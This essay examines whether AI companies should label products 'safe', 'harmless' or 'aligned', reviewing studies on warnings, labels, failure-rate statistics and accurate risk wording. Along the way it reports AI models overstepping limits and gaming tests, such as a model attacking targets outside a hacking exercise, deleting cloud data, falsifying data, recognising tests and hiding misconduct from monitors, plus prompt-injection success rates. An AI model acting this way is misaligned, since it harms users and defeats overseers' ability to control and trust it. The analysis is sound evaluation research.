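California's suit against OpenAI could discourage candour in another way. The state's lawyers argue that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and they point out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That is fair, because a company that knows about a danger should guard against it. But a cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude that the company should publish fewer warnings as well as fewer assurances.

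## Does the case against "non-lethal" apply to "safe", "harmless" and "aligned" AI?

Fear of lawsuits may lead a company to avoid the word "safe", but that doesn't show that its customers would be better off without the word. For that, someone needs the argument that critics have made against "non-lethal". Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. People who hear the word take it as a guarantee.
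2. The product causes the harm that the word denies, and does so often enough to matter.
3. People who believe the guarantee act differently, for example by taking less care.
4. A different word would correct their belief.
5. The benefit of changing the word exceeds the cost.

The first two premises are enough to support the objection that companies shouldn't mislead people, and the United Nations dropped "non-lethal" on roughly those grounds. The claim that a new word will prevent injuries requires all five premises, and there is little evidence for the last three, even for weapons.

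### Do people hear a guarantee?

ISO and IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from every hazard. Research on seals of approval suggests that people read too much into other assurances too. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered business and security practices, but it also led shoppers to expect better products. Similarly, if a company tests a chatbot for sexual content and calls it "safe", a parent could assume that the company also tested how it responds to a suicidal teenager.

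"Harmless" looks like an even stronger promise, but people use it loosely in everyday speech. Someone who calls a neighbour's dog harmless means that it won't bite, not that it will never damage anything.

Most people outside the field have probably never heard software called "aligned", so the word can hardly sound like a guarantee to them. Officials and corporate buyers who know the term are more likely to take it as an assurance that the system does what its owners want. The word might also suggest that the system is on their side. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, found a small effect of this kind. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios and answer questions about the technology. The "trustworthy" group was more inclined to agree that such AI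 cares about people's well-being. But this group had read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some participants may only have been repeating the guidelines.

### Does AI cause the harm that the word denies?

Whether the case against "non-lethal" applies to "safe" depends on which harm a buyer has in mind, because "safe" covers so many. Researchers have measured the harm of acting on poor medical advice fairly well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial, participants had to work out what illness a person might have and what to do about it, either with a chatbot or, in the control group, with any source they liked. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

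A company that had tested only the models would have had impressive results without knowing how little the models helped users. Chatbot users did no better or worse than the control group, so the trial doesn't show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than looking symptoms up elsewhere. But it does undermine safety claims that rest only on tests of the model.

People also can't always tell when the advice is wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers to medical questions, five of them inaccurate. Of the participants, 27% agreed that an inaccurate answer about chest pain was accurate, and 36% said the same of one about a headache with disturbed vision. These figures are rough, because the researchers classified the answers without a clinician's help.

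Lawsuits describe much worse outcomes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* reports a case in which Google's chatbot, Gemini, allegedly encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide. If the allegation is true, that one case is enough to refute "harmless", but it is almost no evidence of how often such cases occur.

A developer can't make a chatbot harmless by having it refuse more requests. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a paper on how child safety experts evaluate chatbots, points out that standard tests treat a refusal as safe even when it may leave a child worse off. A 12-year-old who tells a chatbot that someone at home is hitting her, and gets only an apology and a refusal, may not ask anyone else for help.

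For "aligned", the relevant harm is that the system does something its developers or users did not intend. This has happened in tests, as with Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned hacking, but it is much less clear how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Could a system be fully aligned, and would it then be safe?

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that fully aligning autonomous robots with human values is impossible in theory as well as in practice if the robots keep learning after people start using them. They give four reasons. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everybody. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that people rely on.

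Only the last of these is much of an obstacle to alignment in the narrower sense of doing what a developer or user intends. A company can know what it wants from a coding assistant even if society never agrees on what is good. So it seems too strong to call this narrower kind of alignment "impossible in theory". It would be fair to say that nobody knows how to guarantee it, and that is enough to make it risky to call a system "aligned" without qualification.

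If some misalignment will always remain, van Lier and colleagues think developers should ask which misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height of the fall, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. Van Lier and colleagues then set three conditions for accepting the risk that remains:

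- It must be limited, which depends on more than likelihood and severity. It also matters how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can undo the damage.
- Someone must be able to justify it publicly, including who bears it and who had the power to accept it. A robot that endangers only a few warehouse workers could still fail this condition if they carry all the risk and had no say.
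- The judgement must stay open to revision. Playground equipment that was safe when it was installed has since burned children as summers have grown hotter.

The Pentagon's procedure for non-lethal weapons would have trouble meeting the condition about justification, because it gives the civilians who might be hit no say. So would an AI company that decides by itself how much risk to impose on the public. But van Lier and colleagues don't give a number for any of the conditions, so two developers could apply them honestly and reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

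Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) raises a different difficulty, which is that even a system with no misalignment left could hurt people. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for a self-driving car. The car must get into the correct lane before a turn, and it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply (by more than 2 metres per second squared). A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of cyclists would fully meet the first requirement but could violate the second.

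Developers could reply that a properly aligned car would try to protect cyclists too. Khlaaf answers that good intentions don't remove the need to look for hazards, since complex systems fail in ways nobody specified. This is persuasive as a point about method, because an engineer who wants to know whether a car endangers cyclists has to study cyclists, however well the car follows its instructions.

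Khlaaf also explains why it is so hard to test whether a general chatbot is "safe". Makers of self-driving cars define the conditions a car is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather, and then look for hazards within this "operational design domain". Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general AI model has too many possible uses for a safety evaluation to be practical. A company can still assess its chatbot for one use, such as explaining homework to 15-year-olds. But "safe" on its own doesn't specify a use, so testers have no clear place to start.

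Limiting misalignment and checking for hazards are therefore separate jobs, and a company that has done one can't claim credit for the other.

### Do labels change what people do?

A general warning seems to do very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, the researchers showed them an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. These students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

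That result may not apply to more trusting people. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people in earlier experiments had given to advisers, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The trial was also so small that it could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on flattery, in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and three others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third also stated that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships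 and well-being.

The plain "AI" banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. But these banners did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

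This is the best evidence against relying on a label, though the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the strongest banner, people's belief that they were right fell by 0.09 standard deviations. That fall is not statistically significant, but it isn't much smaller than the fall in trust, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20. The contrast with trust is clearer for willingness to make amends, which barely changed.

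Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people notice when an AI makes things up, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it covers, describing where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

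Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested specific warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that sent each exchange to a second AI model for review. If that model found a problem, such as flattery or a suspiciously precise fact, the extension showed a small notice below the answer, which users could open for an explanation. Nearly all of them reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a visible change in behaviour, though one participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The extension also displayed a notice when it found no issues, which some users might well take to mean that the answer was correct.

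*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers could even backfire by causing overconfidence, but its evidence is too limited to establish this. The study covered 52 mostly young, well-educated people, relied on their own ratings, and did not check whether any of them had read the disclaimer.

Reassuring labels also do less than sellers might hope. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest it. One group heard nothing about how anyone had checked their automated adviser. A second group learned that an agency well known for inspecting cars had certified it, and a third that mathematicians had proved it worked, with "formal guarantees for its correct functioning". (The rest had a human adviser.)

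| What people learned about the automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified by an agency | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proved correct | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The amounts varied so much from person to person that the proof could still have raised investment by up to about €12,000, but it didn't transform people's behaviour. Tausch and colleagues then told participants whether the investment had made or lost money, and this changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. Drivers seem to behave similarly, since their experience of a car's automation can outweigh its name.

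Other research on positive labels is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one possible explanation, that labels raise trust mainly in moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very good or very bad ones. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 28 students. The researchers told them that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students expected to perform better with it but did not, and afterwards they did not rate it as easier to use.

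Information about performance had a larger effect in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), in which 340 American patients chose between pairs of invented labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients were 14.1% to 19.3% more likely to trust the app if the label gave high accuracy figures, reported regulatory approval, mentioned a doctor's oversight or explained what the app added to usual care. They cared less about how the company would manage safety problems. So a developer with good figures has a commercial reason to print them, although figures from a poor test can impress people just as much.

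These experiments suggest that labels change people's expectations more easily than their behavior. That weakens the case for rewording, but also the case for keeping the old words, since "safe" may not be winning companies much trust either. None of the researchers compared "safe" with another word on a real chatbot. The effect could be larger for parents deciding whether to let a child use one, because they often have to decide before they have any experience of the product.

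### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Police use a baton to hurt someone or threaten to. People who hear "non-lethal" therefore already expect pain, and understand the word as a limit on how severe it will be. People who open an AI assistant to plan a holiday may not have been thinking about danger, so "less harmful assistant" would seem strange to them because it raises the subject of harm.

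The person at risk is different too. An officer who believes a Taser can't kill endangers someone else, who has no chance to read the label. Chatbot users often risk their own health or money, and can protect themselves if they know what to check. Accurate information could therefore help chatbot users more than it helps people whom police might shock, provided it tells users what to do.

"Less-lethal" also has an obvious comparator, the firearm, even if officers would often not have fired one. A general AI assistant has a different comparator for each use, since it might replace a doctor, a search engine, an earlier model or nothing. The researchers in the medical trial sensibly let the control group use whatever they normally would. But that trial covered only one task, and a company would have to make the same kind of comparison for hundreds of others before it could call the whole product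 "safer".

No one can calculate from past cases how often AI causes a global catastrophe, because there have been none. With everyday harms, AI companies have an advantage over American police, who don't know how many times they have used a Taser. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count every conversation, but it still has to find out which ones ended badly, and users' privacy limits how far it can look.

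Any figure an AI company publishes about a model may soon be out of date. When journalists reported the medical trial, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had already retired the model tested and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The reply is fair, but it implies that good results for an old model are also a poor guide to newer ones. A police force that buys a launcher, by contrast, can expect it to behave the same way next year.

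Some chatbot users also work hard to get around the safeguards, whereas a person whom police are about to shock has no wish to make the Taser more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot refuses 999,999 out of every million dangerous requests when people phrase them at random. That rate is much less reassuring if one determined user finds the wording that works and posts it online.

Finally, copies of an AI model can all fail at once. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts tend to fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of flaws in its design, which every copy shares. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year (these figures are invented). If their systems fail independently, about ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year. If they all use one model with a hidden flaw, all 1,000 may have a failure in one year out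 of 100, and none in the other 99. The average is ten a year in both cases. But the hospitals that share a model have about a 90% chance of no failures in the first ten years, and could then truthfully advertise a perfect record. A record of no incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a weapon, at least for the worst failures.

### Objections to changing the words

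Critics of relabelling could argue that a softer word mainly protects the seller. OpenAI has already benefited from its warnings in court. When journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it made up an accusation that radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for libel in Georgia and lost in May 2025 (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). According to the think tank AEI, one of the judge's reasons was that OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about false answers. A similar warning made no measurable difference to the medical students. So a warning could benefit a company without helping its users.

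The protection has limits. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link he had given it, which was a much more specific reason for doubt than a general disclaimer. *AI Enters the Exam Room*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, says that an injured person's lawyers in a product liability case could argue that a disclaimer such as "not intended for diagnosis" is inadequate if the product's design invites people to use it for diagnosis. In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. On balance, the objection is a poor reason to keep a false word, though it does show that a new word should not replace other duties.

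Another worry is that modest language makes a risky product look respectable. Some police agencies may have relaxed their rules for weapons that seemed unlikely to kill, and a company might likewise announce that its model's misalignment is "acceptable" and sell the model to more customers. Van Lier and colleagues anticipate this and reject the idea that a risk is acceptable because it is inevitable, or because a market has accepted it, since the people affected may lack information or alternatives. Their answer works for anyone who reads the conditions attached to "acceptable", but an advertiser would probably leave those conditions out.

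Franker wording could also frighten people away from something useful. Denecke and Gabarron warn that too much scepticism might stop people from benefiting from health chatbots. The evidence so far suggests that this effect is small. In the flattery experiment, the stronger banners lowered people's stated intention to return by only 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, and a chatbot that flatters people should lose some users. Dorsch and Deroy found no disadvantage in using "reliable" instead of "trustworthy", but both words are positive, so we can't infer from their result how people would react to a plain statement of risk.

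Any new wording may lose its effect over time. People stop noticing warnings they see all the time, which is why Elangovan and colleagues tried to show specific concerns with evidence and avoid vague ones. A replacement word could also take on the old meaning, as "gold" did for "light" cigarettes. This is a serious objection to swapping one adjective for another. It applies less to a specific warning that appears only when there is something to warn about, though people might ignore even that if it were often wrong.

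The military objects that a word with a good definition doesn't need replacing. A good definition may be enough for AI researchers who use "aligned" among themselves, but not for people outside the field, as the shoppers who misread the WebTrust seal showed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* adds that misusing established safety terms can give people "a false sense of safety", so a word with a respectable technical meaning may mislead them more than an obvious boast would.

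Independent certification could help by tying a word to a standard that outsiders check. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certification and says it needs support from regulators and the market, but accepts that it may change nothing if buyers don't care about it. That concern seems justified, given the participants who barely responded to a certified investment adviser.

### A verdict on each word

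The table applies the five premises to each word when a company uses it, without qualification, to describe a product.

| Premise | "Safe" | "Harmless" | "Aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hear a guarantee | Probably | Probably, though some take it loosely | Doubtful for the public, more likely for officials and business buyers |
| The denied harm occurs often enough to matter | Probably for some everyday harms, unknown for catastrophes | Yes, because it denies every harm | Yes in some tests, unclear in ordinary use |
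| The belief changes what people do | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| A new word would correct it | Probably not another adjective | Probably not another adjective | No, if the new word still describes only alignment |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Probably, because the cost is low | Yes for products | Yes in advertising, no in research |

The case against "non-lethal" applies fairly well to "safe", but mainly as an argument about honesty. The word "safe" probably misleads the public, and it is too vague to test unless a company says which harm and which use it means. There is much less reason to think that dropping the word would make people more careful. The argument doesn't apply to "AI safety" as the name of a research field.

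"Harmless" is the easiest word to reject. It means that a system causes no harm, which no developer could show, and it has no technical definition that would narrow the claim. But leading developers seldom seem to call finished products harmless, so dropping the word would change little. Researchers can still use it to describe a training goal.

The argument fits "aligned" least well. Many people hear no guarantee in the word, and researchers need a term for whether a system does what its developers intend. The greater danger is that a buyer who knows the term will treat it as a finding about safety. A hospital manager might then let an "aligned" system change patients' records with less supervision, and changing the label to "better aligned" would not correct the mistake.

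## Which wording would state an AI system's residual risk accurately?

To describe an AI system's residual risk accurately, a developer has to state what can go wrong, for whom and how often, and how good the evidence is. Three or four sentences can cover most of this. An adjective such as "better aligned" is not enough, because it would not tell a hospital manager how often the system puts the wrong dose in a patient's record.

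### The parts of an accurate claim

A company that wants to replace the slogan "safe for teens" could start by naming one harm, such as answers that encourage self-harm, and deciding what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. A model's failure rate cannot fall as the definition widens, so a company could lower its published failure rate by choosing the narrowest definition.

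The claim should also specify users and uses. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, criticises companies that test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim that it can reason. Safety claims can also go beyond what was tested. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes a list of the languages tested, because a developer may advertise a model as multilingual without testing it in every language.

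A failure rate needs two counts in the same unit, failures and tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with both counts. Kaur also notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, counts failures by prompt rather than by answer. Four of 328 test prompts led to an answer worse than a standard refusal, but the model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. The rate of bad answers, which is the rate that matters to users, is therefore unknown.

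OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a better example. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had two models redo the final step in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. With so few flags, Astra's true rate on such tasks could plausibly be from about 0.04% to 0.09%, but that whole range is below the plausible range for Sol.

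Test conditions can affect an AI system's behavior more than the choice of model does. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Quoting either figure without describing the instructions would be misleading.

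Residual risk also depends on how people reach the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai. Another company building an app on the same model would have to write its own instructions.

The claim also needs a model version and a date, partly because developers correct their figures. OpenAI published Astra's health scores on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September because it had set up the tests wrongly.

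The quality of the evidence is harder to summarise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days and Astra showed that it suspected a test in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Finally, the company should list the important things that nobody tested, such as very long conversations.

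### What fits on a label

A short label has room for the harm, the use, the rate or comparison, and the version and date. A linked document has to cover what counts as a failure, how the company chose its tests, how good the evidence is, and most of the untested uses. Kaur's template for reporting a test with no failures has 22 fields, and few parents will read them.

The linked document can add detail, but it should not contradict what the label implies, for the same reason that fine print may not correct a false headline under American consumer law. If teenagers are likely to talk to a chatbot for hours and the company tested only short conversations, the label should disclose that.

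Qualifications are easily lost when a claim is shortened. In the system card, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, then adds a sentence about limitations, including the model's awareness of tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same claim without that sentence.

Complete documentation can mislead too, because a developer could describe a very poor test in full. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system that scores how fully developers document their tests, and warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing.

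### Ten candidate terms

| Term | What it asserts | Likely misreading | When a company can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The remaining risk is tolerable | Nothing bad will happen to anyone | Rarely alone; with a named harm and use, and a published limit that the product meets |
| "Safer than" | Less risk than a named alternative | Safe, or safer in every respect | When it has compared the same harm in the same use |
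| "Less harmful" | Less harm than something, often unnamed | Someone has counted injured people and found few | When it names the comparator and has measured effects on people |
| "Low-risk" | The risk is below some line | The risk is close to zero | When it states the line and who drew it |
| "Risk-reduced" | Someone has lowered the risk | Little risk remains | When it gives figures for before and after |
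| "Resistant to" | A named attack or failure usually does not succeed | It never succeeds | When it gives the success rate and the number of attempts |
| "Tested for" | Someone ran a test | The product passed | When it puts the result beside the phrase |
| "With safeguards" | Protective measures exist | They are always on, and they work | When they run on the version the buyer will use, and it has measured how often they fail |
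| "Aligned" | The system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend | It is harmless and needs little supervision | As a research goal, but hardly ever as a finding about a product |
| "Better aligned than" | It departs from those intentions less often than another model | It is safer overall | When both models did the same tasks, and it says what else changed |

"Tested for" is the easiest wording to abuse, because it remains true even if the model failed the test. "Risk-reduced" is almost as weak, because a company could use it after lowering the risk by 1%. It resembles Taser's revised sentences about "minimizing" injury in this respect.

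"Resistant to" is one of the better short terms, for the same reasons as "slip resistant", but a claim that uses it should still state how many attempts the attacker had. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own tests. But on a different set of attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time. The 8.5% figure is more useful to a company whose attackers can keep trying.

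A product described as "with safeguards" may still handle some conversations without them. Anthropic first released models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on some conversations with contractors, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

"Better aligned than" fits OpenAI's results for Astra overall, but not for every fault. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords, so a company that worries mainly about stolen passwords might prefer Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less of its misconduct. The monitor reads that reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could be misconduct that the monitor missed. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra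 evaded monitors mainly when OpenAI had instructed it to.

Even "harmless" can be acceptable if it describes a model's answers rather than the model itself. Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for Opus 5, which measure how the model handles harmful requests. A reader can ask how high the rate was and who judged the answers, questions that wouldn't make sense if the company had called Opus 5 harmless.

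### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 3,000 representative requests and finds no harmful answers. It could truthfully write "no harmful answers in 3,000 tests", but many readers would take this to mean the rate is zero.

If 0.1% of the chatbot's answers were harmful, the chance of getting 3,000 harmless ones in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit.

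If people send the chatbot a million such requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the company's tests cannot rule out 1,000. The company would need three million tests without a harmful answer to bring the upper limit down to one a day.

Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 requests were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish requests is 1%, ten times the limit for all requests.

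Finding one harmful answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, although "one in 3,000" looks much worse than "none" in an advertisement. A company that fixes the fault and repeats the same 3,000 requests can't claim a clean result, because it has adjusted the chatbot to them.

Kaur uses this arithmetic partly to defend safety tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A small test is enough for a fairly common harm, because 299 clean answers give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all answers are harmful. A company would need about 300,000 clean answers to support a rate of one in 100,000, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 questions.

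The tests must also be independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one question, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. If the 3,000 requests came from 120 questions with 25 versions each, and the correlation between versions was a modest 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about 880 independent tests by Kaur's method. The upper limit would then rise to roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 harmful answers a day. Similarly, an expert attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one test.

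The limit also depends on how many of the failures are noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the AI system that grades the chatbot's answers catches only half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Developers can try to estimate rates too low to measure directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, and studied how the highest probability rose as they tried more requests. This let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Such forecasts are useful because a seemingly safe model can produce harmful answers once enough people use it, as *Estimating Tail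 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found in many cases. A label should still identify them as forecasts.

### Tests that do not represent real use

The 0.1% limit holds only if the 3,000 requests resemble the ones people send in real use. Suppose 5% of real requests come late in very long conversations, the chatbot answers 10% of those harmfully, and the company tested only short conversations. Out of a million requests a day, 5,000 would then get harmful answers, five times the limit, and the tests would still show none. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in real use without some reason to think the tests represent that use.

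Kaur also compared two well-known sets of dangerous test questions with 9,089 questions from real users. The test questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The real questions came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the tests miss what attackers ask.

Unrepresentative tests can also overstate a risk. OpenAI builds some tests from requests that its earlier models handled badly, and it warns readers not to treat those tests' error rates as typical of ordinary use.

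Models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the company will publish a failure rate that is too low.

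Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reduce this problem by replaying real conversations that people had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off before an answer and have the new model write that answer. They then compared forecasts from these replays with what happened after release. For types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's difficult test requests.

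Forecasts of the rate itself were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for a fault in which GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A company that publishes such a forecast should therefore give a much wider range than one calculated from the sample size alone. The method also misses very rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replays.

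### How people read "unlikely", "common" and "rare"

A company might prefer to write that harmful answers are "rare" instead of giving any of these figures, but people disagree widely about what such words mean.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for a probability of up to 33% and "very unlikely" for up to 10%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, summarises experiments by Budescu and colleagues on how people read these terms. Readers' interpretations often did not match the panel's, and some readers put the terms in the wrong order. They also tended to overestimate low probabilities, reading "very unlikely" as more likely than the panel intended. Giving them the panel's table of definitions helped only slightly.

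Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. The researchers suggest that some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. People could read claims about AI catastrophes in the same way. One expert might call a 1% chance "low" because the number is small, while another calls it "high" because so much is at stake.

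People usually overestimate the risks of medicines. European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect 1–10% of patients, and "rare" for those that affect 0.01–0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

| Side effect | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
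|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| "Rare" | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Giving numbers greatly reduced the overestimate but did not remove it, since 2.1% is still more than 20 times the top of the official range for "rare". The wording may also affect what people do. *Words or numbers*, a review that combined several experiments, found that words had a larger effect than numbers on whether people said they would take a medicine. So a company whose chatbot fails once in 10,000 answers may put off more customers by calling failures "rare" than by giving the figure.

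Numbers seem to clarify a probability term most when they appear next to it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on terms that American intelligence agencies use. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", people's interpretations matched the official ones 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Making people click or hover to see the ranges did not help much. This is a reason to put the most important figure on the label rather than behind a link.

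But a word can still mislead readers when a number appears beside it. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets* reports a survey of 1,003 people in England who read the official descriptions, which combine a word with a number. 45% thought they would be likely or very likely to have a side effect described as "common", which means it affects at most one patient in ten. A company that has a number should probably print it without the word.

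### Grave harms that have never happened

Counting failures in tests doesn't help much in estimating the risk of a global catastrophe. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol triggered it in the 54,218 replayed tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks. No feasible number of tests would bring that limit low enough to be reassuring if one such action could cause a disaster.

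A developer can instead publish the level of risk it judges the system to pose, its reasons, and its confidence in those reasons. The level needs a definition, such as "low, by which we mean less than one in 1,000 a year". The IPCC's likelihood scale would be too coarse, because its lowest step covers everything from 0 to 1%. A one-in-200 chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance would get the same label.

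The reasons should include the most important one, which in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct. Anthropic also listed eight routes by which a misaligned model might help cause a catastrophe, and judged the risk from any other route to be low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, calls that judgment unsatisfying because it rests on little more than Anthropic having tried hard to think of other routes. But because Anthropic published the list, anyone who thinks of a ninth route can point out that it is missing.

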